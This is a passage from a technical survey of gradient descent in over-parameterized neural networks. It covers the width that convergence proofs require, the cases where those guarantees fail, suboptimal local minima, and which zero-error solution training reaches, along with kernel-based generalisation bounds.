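Three groups extended the result to deep networks in late 2018. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved it for deep ReLU networks with trained hidden layers. The width must be polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. Gradient descent then reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps polynomial in the same quantities, multiplied by log(1/ε).

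Allen-Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on a lower bound on the gradient. In a neighbourhood of the starting weights, ‖∇L‖² is at least a fixed positive multiple of L, so the neighbourhood contains no stationary point with a positive loss. Gradient descent converges fast enough to stay inside it. The usual proof that a small step lowers the loss does not work for the ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so they proved a weaker smoothness property that is sufficient near the start. Their argument also applies to convolutional and residual networks.

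Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks with smooth nonlinearities and trained all the layers. Ignoring data-dependent factors, their proof requires a width of n⁴ times an exponential function of the depth for fully connected networks, and n⁴ times the square of the depth for residual networks. With one hidden layer, this improves on the n⁶ width required for ReLU networks. Smoothness helps because a smooth neuron's slope changes gradually as its weights move, whereas a ReLU neuron's slope changes abruptly.

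Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018) study binary classification in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*. They assume only that inputs from different classes are some distance apart, so two examples of the same class can be arbitrarily close.

A polynomial width can still have a very large exponent. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state no exponent and say they did not try to make it small. Du and colleagues put the required width at n³⁰, which is 10⁹⁰ for 1,000 examples. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) instead gives n²⁴ as the required number of parameters.

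### How much width the proofs need

Later proofs require far fewer parameters. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, showed that gradient descent on two-layer networks with smooth nonlinearities converges to a nearby global minimum once the number of parameters exceeds about n², where n is the number of training examples. Song and colleagues object that this proof covers training only the first layer and cannot guarantee zero training error with a probability approaching one, even at infinite width. They reduced the requirement to about n^1.5 parameters when both layers are trained.

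Nguyen simplified the argument by looking only at the last hidden layer. When all layers train, H is a sum of one matrix per layer, and none of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of H is therefore at least that of the output layer's matrix, which contains the inner products between the last hidden layer's outputs on the training inputs. The proof only has to show that these outputs don't change too much, and can ignore which neurons switch on or off. As a result, only one layer has to be wide. Its width can be n for specially chosen starting weights, about n² for a standard random start in a two-layer network, and about n³ in deeper networks if the other layers are narrow.

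Nguyen's proof also shows that reaching zero training loss is easier than staying in the linearised regime, because the kernel can change during training as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. Song and colleagues propose starting weights that may avoid the linearised regime while keeping the guarantee of zero training loss.

For classification, the width need hardly depend on n at all. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with labels of +1 and −1 and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y f(x) is positive if the network classifies the example correctly. Their width depends on a margin γ. This measures how far the infinite-width linear model can push every training output to the correct side if no neuron's weight vector moves by more than one unit.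 To reach an average loss of ε, it is enough that

m ≥ 65,536 (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))² / γ⁸

With γ = 0.1 and both δ and ε at 0.01, the bound on width is about 8.0 × 10¹⁴ neurons for 1,000 examples and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ for a million. The constant is huge, but a thousand times more data raises the bound by less than a quarter if the margin stays the same. With random labels, the margin can shrink to about 1/√n, and the bound then grows roughly as n⁴.

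The guarantee applies to the average loss over a set number of steps, which Song and colleagues call a weaker kind of convergence. The proof uses the fact that doubling all the first-layer weights of such a network doubles its output. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) attributes the small width to this property. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) lists a 2021 result by Chen and colleagues that also needs only polylogarithmic width, again under a margin assumption.

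The table compares several requirements. It omits constants, logarithms and the dependence on λ0 or similar quantities, so the last column shows only the effect of the exponent.

| Source | Network | Requirement | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* | Two-layer ReLU | Width n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Du and colleagues | Smooth, fixed depth | Width n⁴ | 10¹² |
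| Zhu | Two-layer tanh | Width n⁴ | 10¹² |
| Nguyen | Deep ReLU | One layer of width n³ | 10⁹ |
| Nguyen | Two-layer ReLU | Width n² | 10⁶ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Two-layer smooth | n² parameters | 10⁶ |
| Song and colleagues | Two-layer smooth | n^1.5 parameters | 32,000 |

Other papers relax different requirements. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives guarantees for deep ReLU networks whose width is polynomial in the number of examples, the input dimension and the depth. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) studies networks that solve differential equations. It controls J directly instead of H, which removes a factor proportional to 1/λ0 from the required width. In *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025), the width grows with the cube of the depth and not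 with n, but the result is local, describing convergence within favourable regions of parameter space.

### Convergence with noise

Full-batch training reaches zero loss without noise, and some kinds of noise do not prevent it. Allen-Zhu et al. and Zou et al. prove separate theorems for SGD, also with polynomial width. For squared loss, SGD converges exponentially fast, as full-batch training does. Noise normally slows convergence near a minimum, but here it fades as the loss falls, because the gradient for every example is zero at an interpolant.

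In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) add constant random noise and a penalty on large weights to gradient flow. Their bound on the expected loss falls exponentially, but only to a positive floor, which is lower when the noise is weaker. For shallow networks, they prove that the loss converges to zero if the noise eventually stops.

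One paper notes that much of the existing theory covers deterministic training because noise tends to push the weights away from their starting values, where the usual proofs no longer work. Its proof shows that λmin(H) stays positive without this restriction, but requires a width of at least order n², up to logarithms and data-dependent factors.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee needs a positive λ0, and parallel inputs can make λ0 zero. A ReLU network without biases always gives twice the output on 2x as on x, so it cannot fit the label 1 on both. If x has length one, the kernel matrix for this pair is

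| H | x | 2x |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2x | 1 | 2 |

and its eigenvalues are 5/2 and 0. According to the training equation, the error component with eigenvalue 0 never changes. Starting from zero, the outputs converge to 0.6 and 1.2, with a loss of 0.1. No network of this kind can do better, so this is still a global minimum.

In general, if H is constant and has a zero eigenvalue, training converges to the best fit that the linear model can achieve. This fit can be a suboptimal minimum for the full network, as in the small lazy network of Chizat and colleagues.

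Nearly parallel inputs cause a milder problem. For two inputs one degree apart, λ0 is about 0.003, compared with 1/3 at 60 degrees. Since the required width grows as 1/λ0⁴, it is nearly 200 million times larger for the closer pair. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero if the dataset grows while the depth stays fixed. Increasing the depth does not drive the smallest eigenvalue of their rescaled kernel to zero, because it is 3/4 in the infinite-depth limit.

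If a network is so narrow that it has fewer trainable parameters than there are training examples, λmin(H) is zero, because the rank of H is at most the number of parameters. The proofs don't cover widths between this minimum and those the theorems require. Networks below the required width can have bad minima, but training may still avoid them.

The third requirement is a small enough step size. With a constant kernel, one step of gradient descent changes the error to

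u(k+1) − y = (I − ηH)(u(k) − y)

so it multiplies each component by 1 − ηλ. A component shrinks only if η is below 2/λ, and all of them shrink only if η is below 2/λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. For the inputs 60 degrees apart, λmax is 2/3 and the limit is 3. At η = 4, each step multiplies the error for the labels (1, 1) by −5/3, so the outputs swing from one side of the labels to the other and get further away each time. A real network may instead leave the linearised regime, where this calculation no longer applies.

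Very slow training can be mistaken for failure. If λmax is 100, λ0 is 0.001 and the step size is 1/λmax, the slowest component needs about 460,000 steps to shrink to 1% of its starting size. If a run ends sooner, its training loss is still positive because it has not reached any minimum.

### Conflicting labels

If the same input appears twice with different labels, no function can fit both, so zero loss is impossible, though gradient descent can still reach the lowest attainable loss. Allen-Zhu and colleagues exclude this case by requiring distinct inputs.

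Suppose an input of length one appears once with the label 0 and once with the label 1. All four entries of H are 1/2, and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the difference between the two outputs, which must always be zero. Starting from zero, both outputs follow

u(t) = ½ (1 − e^(−t))

and converge to 1/2, the average label. The loss converges to 1/4, which is the best possible value.

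The same reasoning applies to larger datasets. For squared loss, replacing each group of identical inputs with a single input that has the group's average label, weighted by the number of copies, changes the loss only by a constant. If the kernel matrix of the distinct inputs stays positive definite, training fits every average label exactly. The remaining loss is positive, but the solution is a global minimum.

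Wrong labels do not usually conflict in this sense. A mislabelled image normally differs at least slightly from every other image in the dataset, so a wide enough network can fit its wrong label exactly. This is how Zhang and colleagues' networks could fit random labels.

### Logistic loss

Squared loss is smallest when the output equals the label, which is a finite value. The logistic loss keeps falling as z grows, from about 0.0067 at z = 5 to 0.000045 at z = 10, and approaches zero only as z goes to infinity. A linear model's training data are separable if some direction in parameter space increases z for every example. Moving further in that direction always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite parameters minimize it. A positive definite H makes the data separable in this way for any labels that don't conflict.

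The network can still classify every training example correctly after a finite training time. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, so no errors remain once the average loss is below (ln 2)/n.

The proofs for logistic loss fix a target loss ε in advance, because the weights have to move further to reach a lower loss. In Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, the limit on each neuron's movement grows with ln(1/ε), and the required width grows with ln²(1/ε). In Zou and colleagues' theorem, the required width grows as 1/ε. Either guarantee therefore covers a network of fixed width only down to a certain loss.

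Training beyond that level can take the network out of the linearised regime, as the earlier one-parameter model, with output α(w² − 1), shows. With squared loss, its kernel stops changing once the output reaches the label, but with logistic loss the output keeps growing, and the kernel is 1 + z/α times its initial size when the output reaches z. The kernel has therefore doubled when z = α, where the loss is about 0.0067 for α = 5 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for α = 100. The output grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so a strongly lazy model can stay close to its linear approximation for any practical length of training, while a weakly lazy one leaves it early.

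## Bad minima in wide networks: whether they exist and whether training finds them

The convergence theorems apply only to the path gradient descent takes from a random initialization. Suboptimal local minima can exist elsewhere in parameter space at any width, but they matter for the hypothesis only if training reaches them from a usual initialization.

### Suboptimal minima at every width

The simplest bad minimum is the single stuck ReLU neuron from the start of the report, repeated m times. If every neuron is inactive on every training input, for example because all the biases are strongly negative, the network outputs the same constant for all of them. Once that constant equals the average label, no small change to the parameters lowers the squared loss.

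A network can also get stuck when every neuron is active on every input. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, use this to construct a bad minimum for almost any dataset. At this minimum, the network's outputs on the training inputs lie on the straight line that best fits the data. In the earlier example with four training points, that line is 1.1x + 0.1. One neuron computes max(0, 1.1x + 1.1), which is positive at all four inputs, and an output bias of −1 lowers the result to 1.1x + 0.1. The other neurons have a bias of 1 and zero weights, so they are active but contribute nothing to the output.

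After any small change to the parameters, all the neurons are still active, and the outputs at the training inputs still lie on a straight line. No straight line has a lower loss than the best one, so this is a local minimum, with a training loss of 0.18. It is suboptimal at any width of three or more, because three neurons can fit the labels exactly:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2)

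This bad minimum does not overfit. Its test error is 0.07, the lowest of the five curves compared earlier.

Yun and colleagues' theorem requires a single output, distinct inputs, at least two hidden neurons and labels that no linear function fits exactly. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) extends the construction to deep ReLU networks, whose local minima include those of linear models.

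Both constructions rely on the straight pieces of the ReLU, but wide networks with smooth nonlinearities can also have suboptimal local minima. In *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, Ding, Li and Sun (2019) disproved a classical theorem that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons has no such minima if it has at least as many neurons as examples. (The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1.)

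A small case shows how their argument works. Suppose the training inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the labels 0, 3 and 0. Give every sigmoid neuron an input weight of zero, the same negative bias and a positive output weight, and choose the output weights so that the network outputs 1 everywhere. The training loss is 2. The sigmoid curves upwards at negative values, so small changes to the parameters give an output of approximately

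f(x) = A + Bx + Cx², with C ≥ 0

The labels curve downwards, and the best straight line through them is the constant 1. Adding an upward curve to this line increases the loss, so small changes to the weights cannot reduce the loss, however many neurons the network has. Three sigmoid neurons with suitable weights can nevertheless fit the labels exactly.

Ding and colleagues prove that bad minima of this kind exist at any depth and width, provided that the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The proof requires at least three examples, and more than d²/2 + 3d/2 for generic inputs with d coordinates, which is more than 65 for d = 10. The nonlinearity only has to curve somewhere, but the proof uses specially chosen labels. In the small case, raising only the third label would tilt the best line, and the flat network would no longer be at a minimum. For one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons,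 one-dimensional inputs and more than five examples, they also find bad minima that remain when the labels change slightly. They prove that there are no bad minima with only one or two examples for a wide class of nonlinearities.

These examples agree with the earlier result that training can stop at a positive loss only where the kernel matrix H has a zero eigenvalue. At both the straight-line minimum and the sigmoid minimum, the gradient of the output depends linearly on x, so H has rank two. There are four training inputs in one case and three in the other, so H has a zero eigenvalue in both.

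The bad minima disappear in deep linear networks, whose layers only take weighted sums. Such a network is linear in its input but not in its parameters, because the weights of different layers multiply each other. Kawaguchi (2016) proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that with squared loss, every local minimum of a deep linear network is global, at any depth and width. The deeper networks still have saddle points at which no direction curves downwards, and these could slow training. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to other differentiable convex losses and shows that it can fail for convex losses that are not differentiable.

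*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that widening a ReLU network does not always remove its bad minima. The labels come from a fixed "teacher" network with three ReLU neurons and two inputs, and the loss is averaged over Gaussian inputs. A "student" network of the same type has a suboptimal local minimum at every width of three or more. Splitting one neuron into several that point in the same direction carries the minimum over to a wider student. Adding a trainable linear connection from the input to the output removes the bad minima where the student's output weights are non-negative, provided that the teacher's output weights are positive and its neurons' directions lie in a plane. Lean, the proof-checking language that Zhu also used, verified the proofs.

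This result is consistent with the convergence theorems, which concern networks that are wide compared with the number of training examples. Zimmermann and colleagues in effect use infinitely many examples, and their results describe only the loss surface, not which points training reaches.

*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes bad local minima from bad valleys, which are regions where every path to a lower loss first goes uphill. Ding and colleagues cite proofs that sufficiently wide networks have no bad valleys. Any bad local minimum in such a network must therefore have a path to lower loss that starts out flat, but gradient descent does not move where the loss is flat.

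### Where random starts lead

Bad minima exist even in networks wide enough for the convergence theorems, but there almost every random start has a global minimum close by.

Narrow networks lack this protection. A deep, narrow ReLU network may even start training with its output stuck at a constant. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) estimates that the probability of this in a ten-layer network is over 60% with three neurons per layer, over 10% with five and about 1% with ten.

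Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, measured how often gradient flow gets stuck in two-layer ReLU networks. Their teacher has 17 neurons, and they again average the loss over Gaussian inputs. Out of 10,000 random starts, 13% reached the global minimum when the student also had 17 neurons, 59% when it had 18, and 99.6% when it had 19. In a separate comparison of training methods in the same paper, gradient descent with 19 neurons reached the global minimum only 77.5% of the time, so the benefit of the second extra neuron is less certain than the benefit of the first.

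In the runs that got stuck, some student neurons pointed away from the teacher neurons they should have matched. The other neurons adjusted to compensate, which cancelled the gradient that would have turned the misdirected ones around. Adding one neuron made bad minima harder to reach. It eliminated those with a single misdirected neuron, but some with two or more survived. These networks are far too small for the convergence theorems to apply.

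Outside the linearised regime, large width alone does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) proves that ReLU networks with many more neurons than they need can converge to a suboptimal stationary point if their starting weights are small enough. The proof uses a simple dataset that two neurons could fit. Early in training, the neurons turn towards a few directions, which can leave the network unable to fit all the data. The small starting weights that cause this failure favour feature learning, whereas under the hypothesis the linearised regime would be the cause.

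*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that SGD and Adam can fail to converge to global minimisers in randomly initialised deep ReLU networks. Its result cannot apply to the very wide networks for which Allen-Zhu and colleagues and Zou and colleagues proved that SGD does converge.

### Unusual starts

Goldblum and colleagues looked for bad minima in a more realistic setting by training a multilayer network on CIFAR-10 from several starting points. One starting point used the all-neurons-active construction to copy a linear classifier they had already trained. Others had unusually large biases, so each neuron tended to be active on all the images or on none.

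| Starting weights | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random start | 4.60 | 0.006 |
| Copy of a linear classifier | 1.570 | 1.570 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 |
| Random biases between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 |
| Random biases between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 |

Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so the networks in the third and fourth rows learned nothing useful. The copied classifier hardly moved, and all its neurons remained active on the whole training set. The last run used SGD without momentum, so no part of each step carried into the next. Its final gradient was more than seven times as large as that of the run from the usual start, so it may just have needed more time.

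Goldblum and colleagues conclude that poor settings easily lead to bad minima, and that networks normally avoid them because practitioners have refined starting weights and training methods over many years. In their experiment, training from the usual starting weights reached almost zero loss, which supports the second claim.

Training from bad initial weights can also lead to a solution that fits the training data perfectly but predicts badly. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained networks on several copies of each training image, with some pixels blanked out and a random label on every copy. After the network had memorised these labels, they trained it on the original images with the true labels. The table gives test accuracies for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Average training accuracy was above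 99.99% in every case.

| Training on the true labels | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With random crops and flips of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD did not undo the effect of the bad start. When training began from weights fitted to random labels, the weights moved a distance equal to about 21% of their final size, compared with 95% from a random start. Liu and colleagues interpret this as SGD making only the small changes needed to fit the true labels. With all three additions, the weights moved about 12 times their final size, and the effect of the bad start disappeared. They found the same pattern with four architectures and four datasets. Under plain SGD, the bad start reduced accuracy by as much as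 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) uses a similar starting point, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. It notes that ordinary SGD would stay there because its noise vanishes at a global minimum.

The networks that started from memorised random labels fit the training data optimally but predict suboptimally on new data. The hypothesis concerns ordinary random starts, from which the same networks reached 84.8% test accuracy even with plain SGD. The experiments also did not keep the networks in the linearised regime.

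### A usual start that gets stuck

The closest proved match to the hypothesis comes from Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*. They study full-batch gradient descent on a network with a single input:

f(x) = c + Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, aᵢx + bᵢ)

Gradient descent trains all the parameters. The weights aᵢ and wᵢ start at random values, with wᵢ of order 1/√m, and the biases bᵢ and c start at zero. This initialization is common, and zero biases were the default in TensorFlow and Keras.

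Each neuron puts a kink in the function at x = −bᵢ/aᵢ. With zero biases, all the kinks start at x = 0, so the function is a straight line on either side of zero. To fit anything more complicated, training has to move some kinks past data points. Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that, for some datasets, no kink ever reaches a data point. The network then converges to the best straight line for the negative inputs and the best straight line for the positive ones.

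The kinks stay near zero because the network learns slopes much faster than intercepts. It adjusts each slope through m output weights at once, so the rate for slopes is proportional to m, while the rate for intercepts does not grow with m. If both best lines pass through the origin, the network only has to learn the slopes, and the error that would move the biases disappears almost immediately. Each bias then moves by only about 1/m^1.5. The smallest aᵢ are typically of order 1/m, and even for those neurons the kink moves by only about 1/√m.

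Their example has six training points:

| Input | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The best line on each side is y = 0, so the trained network outputs about zero at all six points. Its training loss stays at 2 or above, although six neurons are enough to fit every label. The theorem covers any width m if the step size is at most a constant divided by m. Wider networks are more likely to fail, because the probability of escaping falls roughly as 1/√m.

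Here, deterministic training from a standard initialization reaches a suboptimal local minimum in a network that Holzmüller and Steinwart describe as lazy. The hypothesis's second claim predicts this outcome.

The convergence theorem does not apply because H is singular. On either side of zero, the output's gradient with respect to each parameter is a linear function of x. H therefore acts on only four patterns in the outputs, a slope and an intercept on each side, so its rank is four however many neurons or examples there are. With six examples, two of its eigenvalues are zero. The labels here are orthogonal to all four patterns, so multiplying them by H gives exactly zero, and the training equation never moves the outputs towards them.

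Inputs on a line are all parallel, so the theorem for two-layer networks does not apply to them. A singular H at the start does not by itself prove that training fails, because H would change if kinks crossed data points. The bound on how far the kinks move shows that they do not cross any.

Random starting biases remove the obstacle. They have the same effect as replacing each input x with the pair (x, 1), and no two of these pairs are parallel. The kinks then start at different places along the line, so a wide enough network can fit every label without moving them. The failure therefore comes from the zero biases combined with the arrangement of the data, not from width or a lack of noise alone.

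A fixed dataset must also meet strict conditions. No input may be zero, each side of zero needs at least two different inputs, and the best-fit line on each side must pass exactly through the origin. Adding three suitably chosen points can make any one-dimensional dataset with no zero inputs meet these conditions, but ordinary data would hardly ever meet them by chance.

For randomly sampled data, Holzmüller and Steinwart assume that the best-fitting lines for the whole population pass through the origin. The lines fitted to a sample of n points then miss it by about 1/√n. The proof works only if this distance stays below a limit slightly under 1/√m, where m is the network's width, so the width has to grow more slowly than n. If, in addition, no inputs fall near zero and the true pattern is not a straight line on each side of zero, gradient descent is not consistent, meaning its test error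 does not approach the best possible value as the data grow. This result applies to networks with fewer neurons than examples, not to the hypothesis's networks, which have far more neurons than examples.

In simulations with data sampled from the six points and n = m², the probability that any kink crossed a data point fell at about the predicted rate of 1/√m. SGD with early stopping behaved similarly. Adding a constant to all the labels, so that the best lines did not pass through the origin, changed the trend at large widths.

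They also tried 33 points in a plane, with three points on each of eleven rays from the origin. Crossings were more common than in one dimension but still became rarer as the width increased from 128 to 8,192. The points on each ray are parallel, so H is singular here too, with rank at most 22.

In all these cases the network underfits. It performs linear regression on each side of zero, or along each ray, and misses any nonlinear pattern. It also cannot fit individual wrong labels, so its poor predictions come from learning too little. The example that best supports the second claim therefore does not support the third.

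## Which zero-error solution gradient descent picks

Solutions with zero training loss can make very different predictions, as the three exact curves in the four-point example did. In the linearised regime, the kernel and the network's starting function determine which of these solutions training reaches.

### The solution in closed form

With a constant kernel, the training equation implies that the output on a new input x changes at the rate −k(x, X) e^(−Ht)(u(0) − y), where k(x, X) is the row of NTK values between x and the n training inputs. If H is positive definite, the integral of e^(−Ht) over all time is H⁻¹. Adding up the changes in the output therefore gives the fully trained network:

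f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) H⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the network's function before training, and f₀(X) lists its values on the training inputs. If x is a training input, k(x, X) is a row of H and the formula returns the label of x.

The parameters end at θ₀ + JᵀH⁻¹(y − f₀(X)), where the rows of J are the starting gradients on the training inputs. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that this is the closest setting to θ₀ at which the linear model has zero error. Every step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of the rows of J, so the total movement is also such a combination. Any other zero-error setting differs from this one by a nonzero vector v with Jv = 0, so v is at right angles to every row of J and therefore to the total movement. By Pythagoras' theorem, the other setting is further from θ₀.

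If f₀ is zero everywhere, the squared distance is yᵀH⁻¹y. The trained function is then the minimum-norm interpolant, which has the smallest norm in the kernel's function space of any function that fits the labels.

The argument uses only the directions of the steps, so it also applies to other losses. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient flow on the linear model reaches the same solution for a general class of losses, including the average of |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|ᵖ for any p above 1. Cross-entropy is not in this class because no finite parameters minimise it.

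If SGD reaches zero loss in the linear model, it reaches the same interpolant as full-batch training, because each SGD step is a combination of rows of J. Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart (2020) find in *Which Minimizer Does My Neural Network Converge To?* that the two methods give essentially the same solution in very wide networks.

Adaptive methods such as AdaGrad can reach a different zero-error solution from gradient descent. Suppose the model is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with both parameters starting at zero, and the only training input is (1, 2), with label 1. Gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the input and ends at (0.2, 0.4). AdaGrad divides each parameter's step by the accumulated size of its past gradients, so it moves both parameters equally and ends at (1/3, 1/3). Both solutions fit the label, but at the new input (1, 0) gradient descent's solution predicts 0.2 and AdaGrad's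 predicts about 0.33. Nonnenmacher, Reeb and Steinwart show that in such cases AdaGrad finds the minimum-norm interpolant of a different kernel. They also find that batch size affects the solution when training is adaptive.

### What the random start leaves behind

The closed form separates into a part that depends on the labels and a part that does not:

f(x) = k(x, X) H⁻¹ y + [f₀(x) − k(x, X) H⁻¹ f₀(X)]

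The first term is the minimum-norm interpolant. The bracketed term is the error from using kernel regression to reconstruct f₀ from its values on the training inputs. It comes from the random initialization and is zero at the training inputs but usually not elsewhere.

In the earlier two-layer ReLU network with two training inputs 60 degrees apart, f₀ has a standard deviation of about 0.71 at any input of length one, however wide the network is. After training, the standard deviation of the leftover is 0.13 halfway between the two inputs and 0.72 in the opposite direction, 150 degrees from both. The minimum-norm interpolant for the labels (1, 1) is only about −0.22 in that opposite direction. The random leftover can therefore be larger, far from the data, than the part of the output learned from the labels.

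Zhang, Xu and colleagues prove that random initialisation increases the test error on average. If the initial function f₀ averages to zero over random initialisations, the expected squared error is the error of the minimum-norm interpolant plus the average square of the part of f₀ that remains after training. This extra term worsens predictions in the linearised regime, but gradient descent isn't stuck at a suboptimal minimum, since the training loss is zero with or without the term.

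There are three simple ways to remove the leftover. The first is to make the starting function small. In the *Fine-Grained Analysis* experiments, Arora and colleagues use starting weights one-hundredth of the usual size. This makes f₀ and the leftover 100 times smaller in their two-layer network but does not change the starting kernel, which depends only on which neurons are active.

Deeper networks depend more strongly on scale. Nonnenmacher and colleagues multiply every layer of an L-layer ReLU network by a factor σ. With zero starting biases, the leftover is proportional to σᴸ, while the minimum-norm interpolant stays the same. Halving σ in a three-layer network divides the leftover by 8, but it also divides the kernel by 64, so training takes 64 times as long at the same learning rate. They suggest lowering σ gradually until the error on held-out data stops improving. When they trained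 networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, test error clearly varied with σ, even among networks trained to the same very low training error.

A second option is to start with two identical copies of the network and subtract one from the other. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) gives the formula for this paired initialisation:

f(x) = (f(x; θ′) − f(x; θ″))/√2, with θ′ = θ″ at the start

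The starting output is exactly zero. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so the kernel is unchanged, but the network has twice as many parameters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who proposed the method, found that it sped up training and improved predictions even in networks outside the linearised regime.

The third option is to average the predictions of several independently initialized networks. Wide networks have almost the same kernel, so they share the first part of the solution, and averaging partly cancels their leftovers. Averaging ten networks would reduce the leftover of 0.72 to about 0.23.

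### Why random labels take longer to fit

With a negligible starting function, the minimum-norm interpolant depends on how the labels relate to the eigenvectors of H. In *Fine-Grained Analysis*, Arora and colleagues first prove that this relation also determines how fast a real network trains, as it does when the kernel is constant. If λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the infinite-width kernel matrix, the training error after s steps is

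‖y − u(s)‖ ≈ √( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ˢ (vᵢ · y)² )

The approximation is as accurate as desired if the network is wide enough and its starting weights are small enough.

This theorem explains the earlier finding that true labels on MNIST and CIFAR images are faster to fit than random ones. Arora and colleagues compared the two using 10,000 training images from two classes of each dataset and a network with 10,000 neurons. The eigenvalues fell quickly from the largest to the smallest, and random labels had components of similar size along all the eigenvectors, including those the network fits slowly. They also constructed the hardest possible labels, which lie entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and these were very slow to fit.

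### A bound on test error

The same components appear in the distance that the weights travel:

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ

Labels along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are slow to fit and also require the weights to move further. Arora and colleagues turn this distance into a bound on test error. They consider all the networks whose weights lie within a distance B of the start and calculate their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs. For a wide network it is about B/√(2n). A standard theorem says that the average loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most about twice this complexity. Since training reaches zero loss after moving a distance of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), the test loss is at most about

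√( 2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n )

The full bound has a second term of order √(log(n/(λ0δ))/n), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The bound applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does. The theorem requires a wide enough network, but the bound does not depend on width, so adding more neurons does not make it worse. One can calculate the main term from the training data alone, before training.

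For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, yᵀH⁻¹y is 3 for the labels (1, 1) and 6 for the labels (1, −1), so the main term of the bound is 1.7 for equal labels and 2.4 for opposite labels. These values are uninformative as bounds because the loss cannot exceed 1, and two examples are far too few for a bound of this kind. Only their ranking is useful, since it shows that the weights move less to fit equal labels on fairly similar inputs than to fit opposite ones.

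With more data, the bound can separate learnable labels from random ones. Arora and colleagues prove that if the labels follow a linear rule y = β · x, where β has length one, then yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 9 for any number of examples n. The main term is then at most 0.13 for 1,000 examples and 0.04 for 10,000. If each label is instead +1 or −1 at random, yᵀH⁻¹y averages at least 2n, because the diagonal entries of H are all 1/2. At that value the main term is 2 for every n, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

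The result for linear rules extends to even powers of β · x, with a limit that grows with the power, and to sums of such functions. The learnable targets therefore include quadratic functions and two-layer networks with a cosine nonlinearity.

Using the same image classes, Arora and colleagues also replaced an increasing share of the training and test labels with random ones. The main term of the bound rose with the share of random labels, and its trend closely matched that of the measured test error. Part of the rise in test error was unavoidable, since no method can predict random test labels, but they calculated the bound from the training data alone. The bound is an upper limit, so a large value does not prove that a network will predict badly.

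### Spectral bias

The eigenvectors of H describe patterns in the labels of one particular training set. For predictions on new inputs, the relevant patterns are the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are functions φ satisfying

E[K(x, x′) φ(x′)] = λ φ(x)

where the average is over inputs x′ from the data distribution. Any target in the span of these functions is a weighted sum of them. Spectral bias is the tendency of training to fit the parts with large eigenvalues first.

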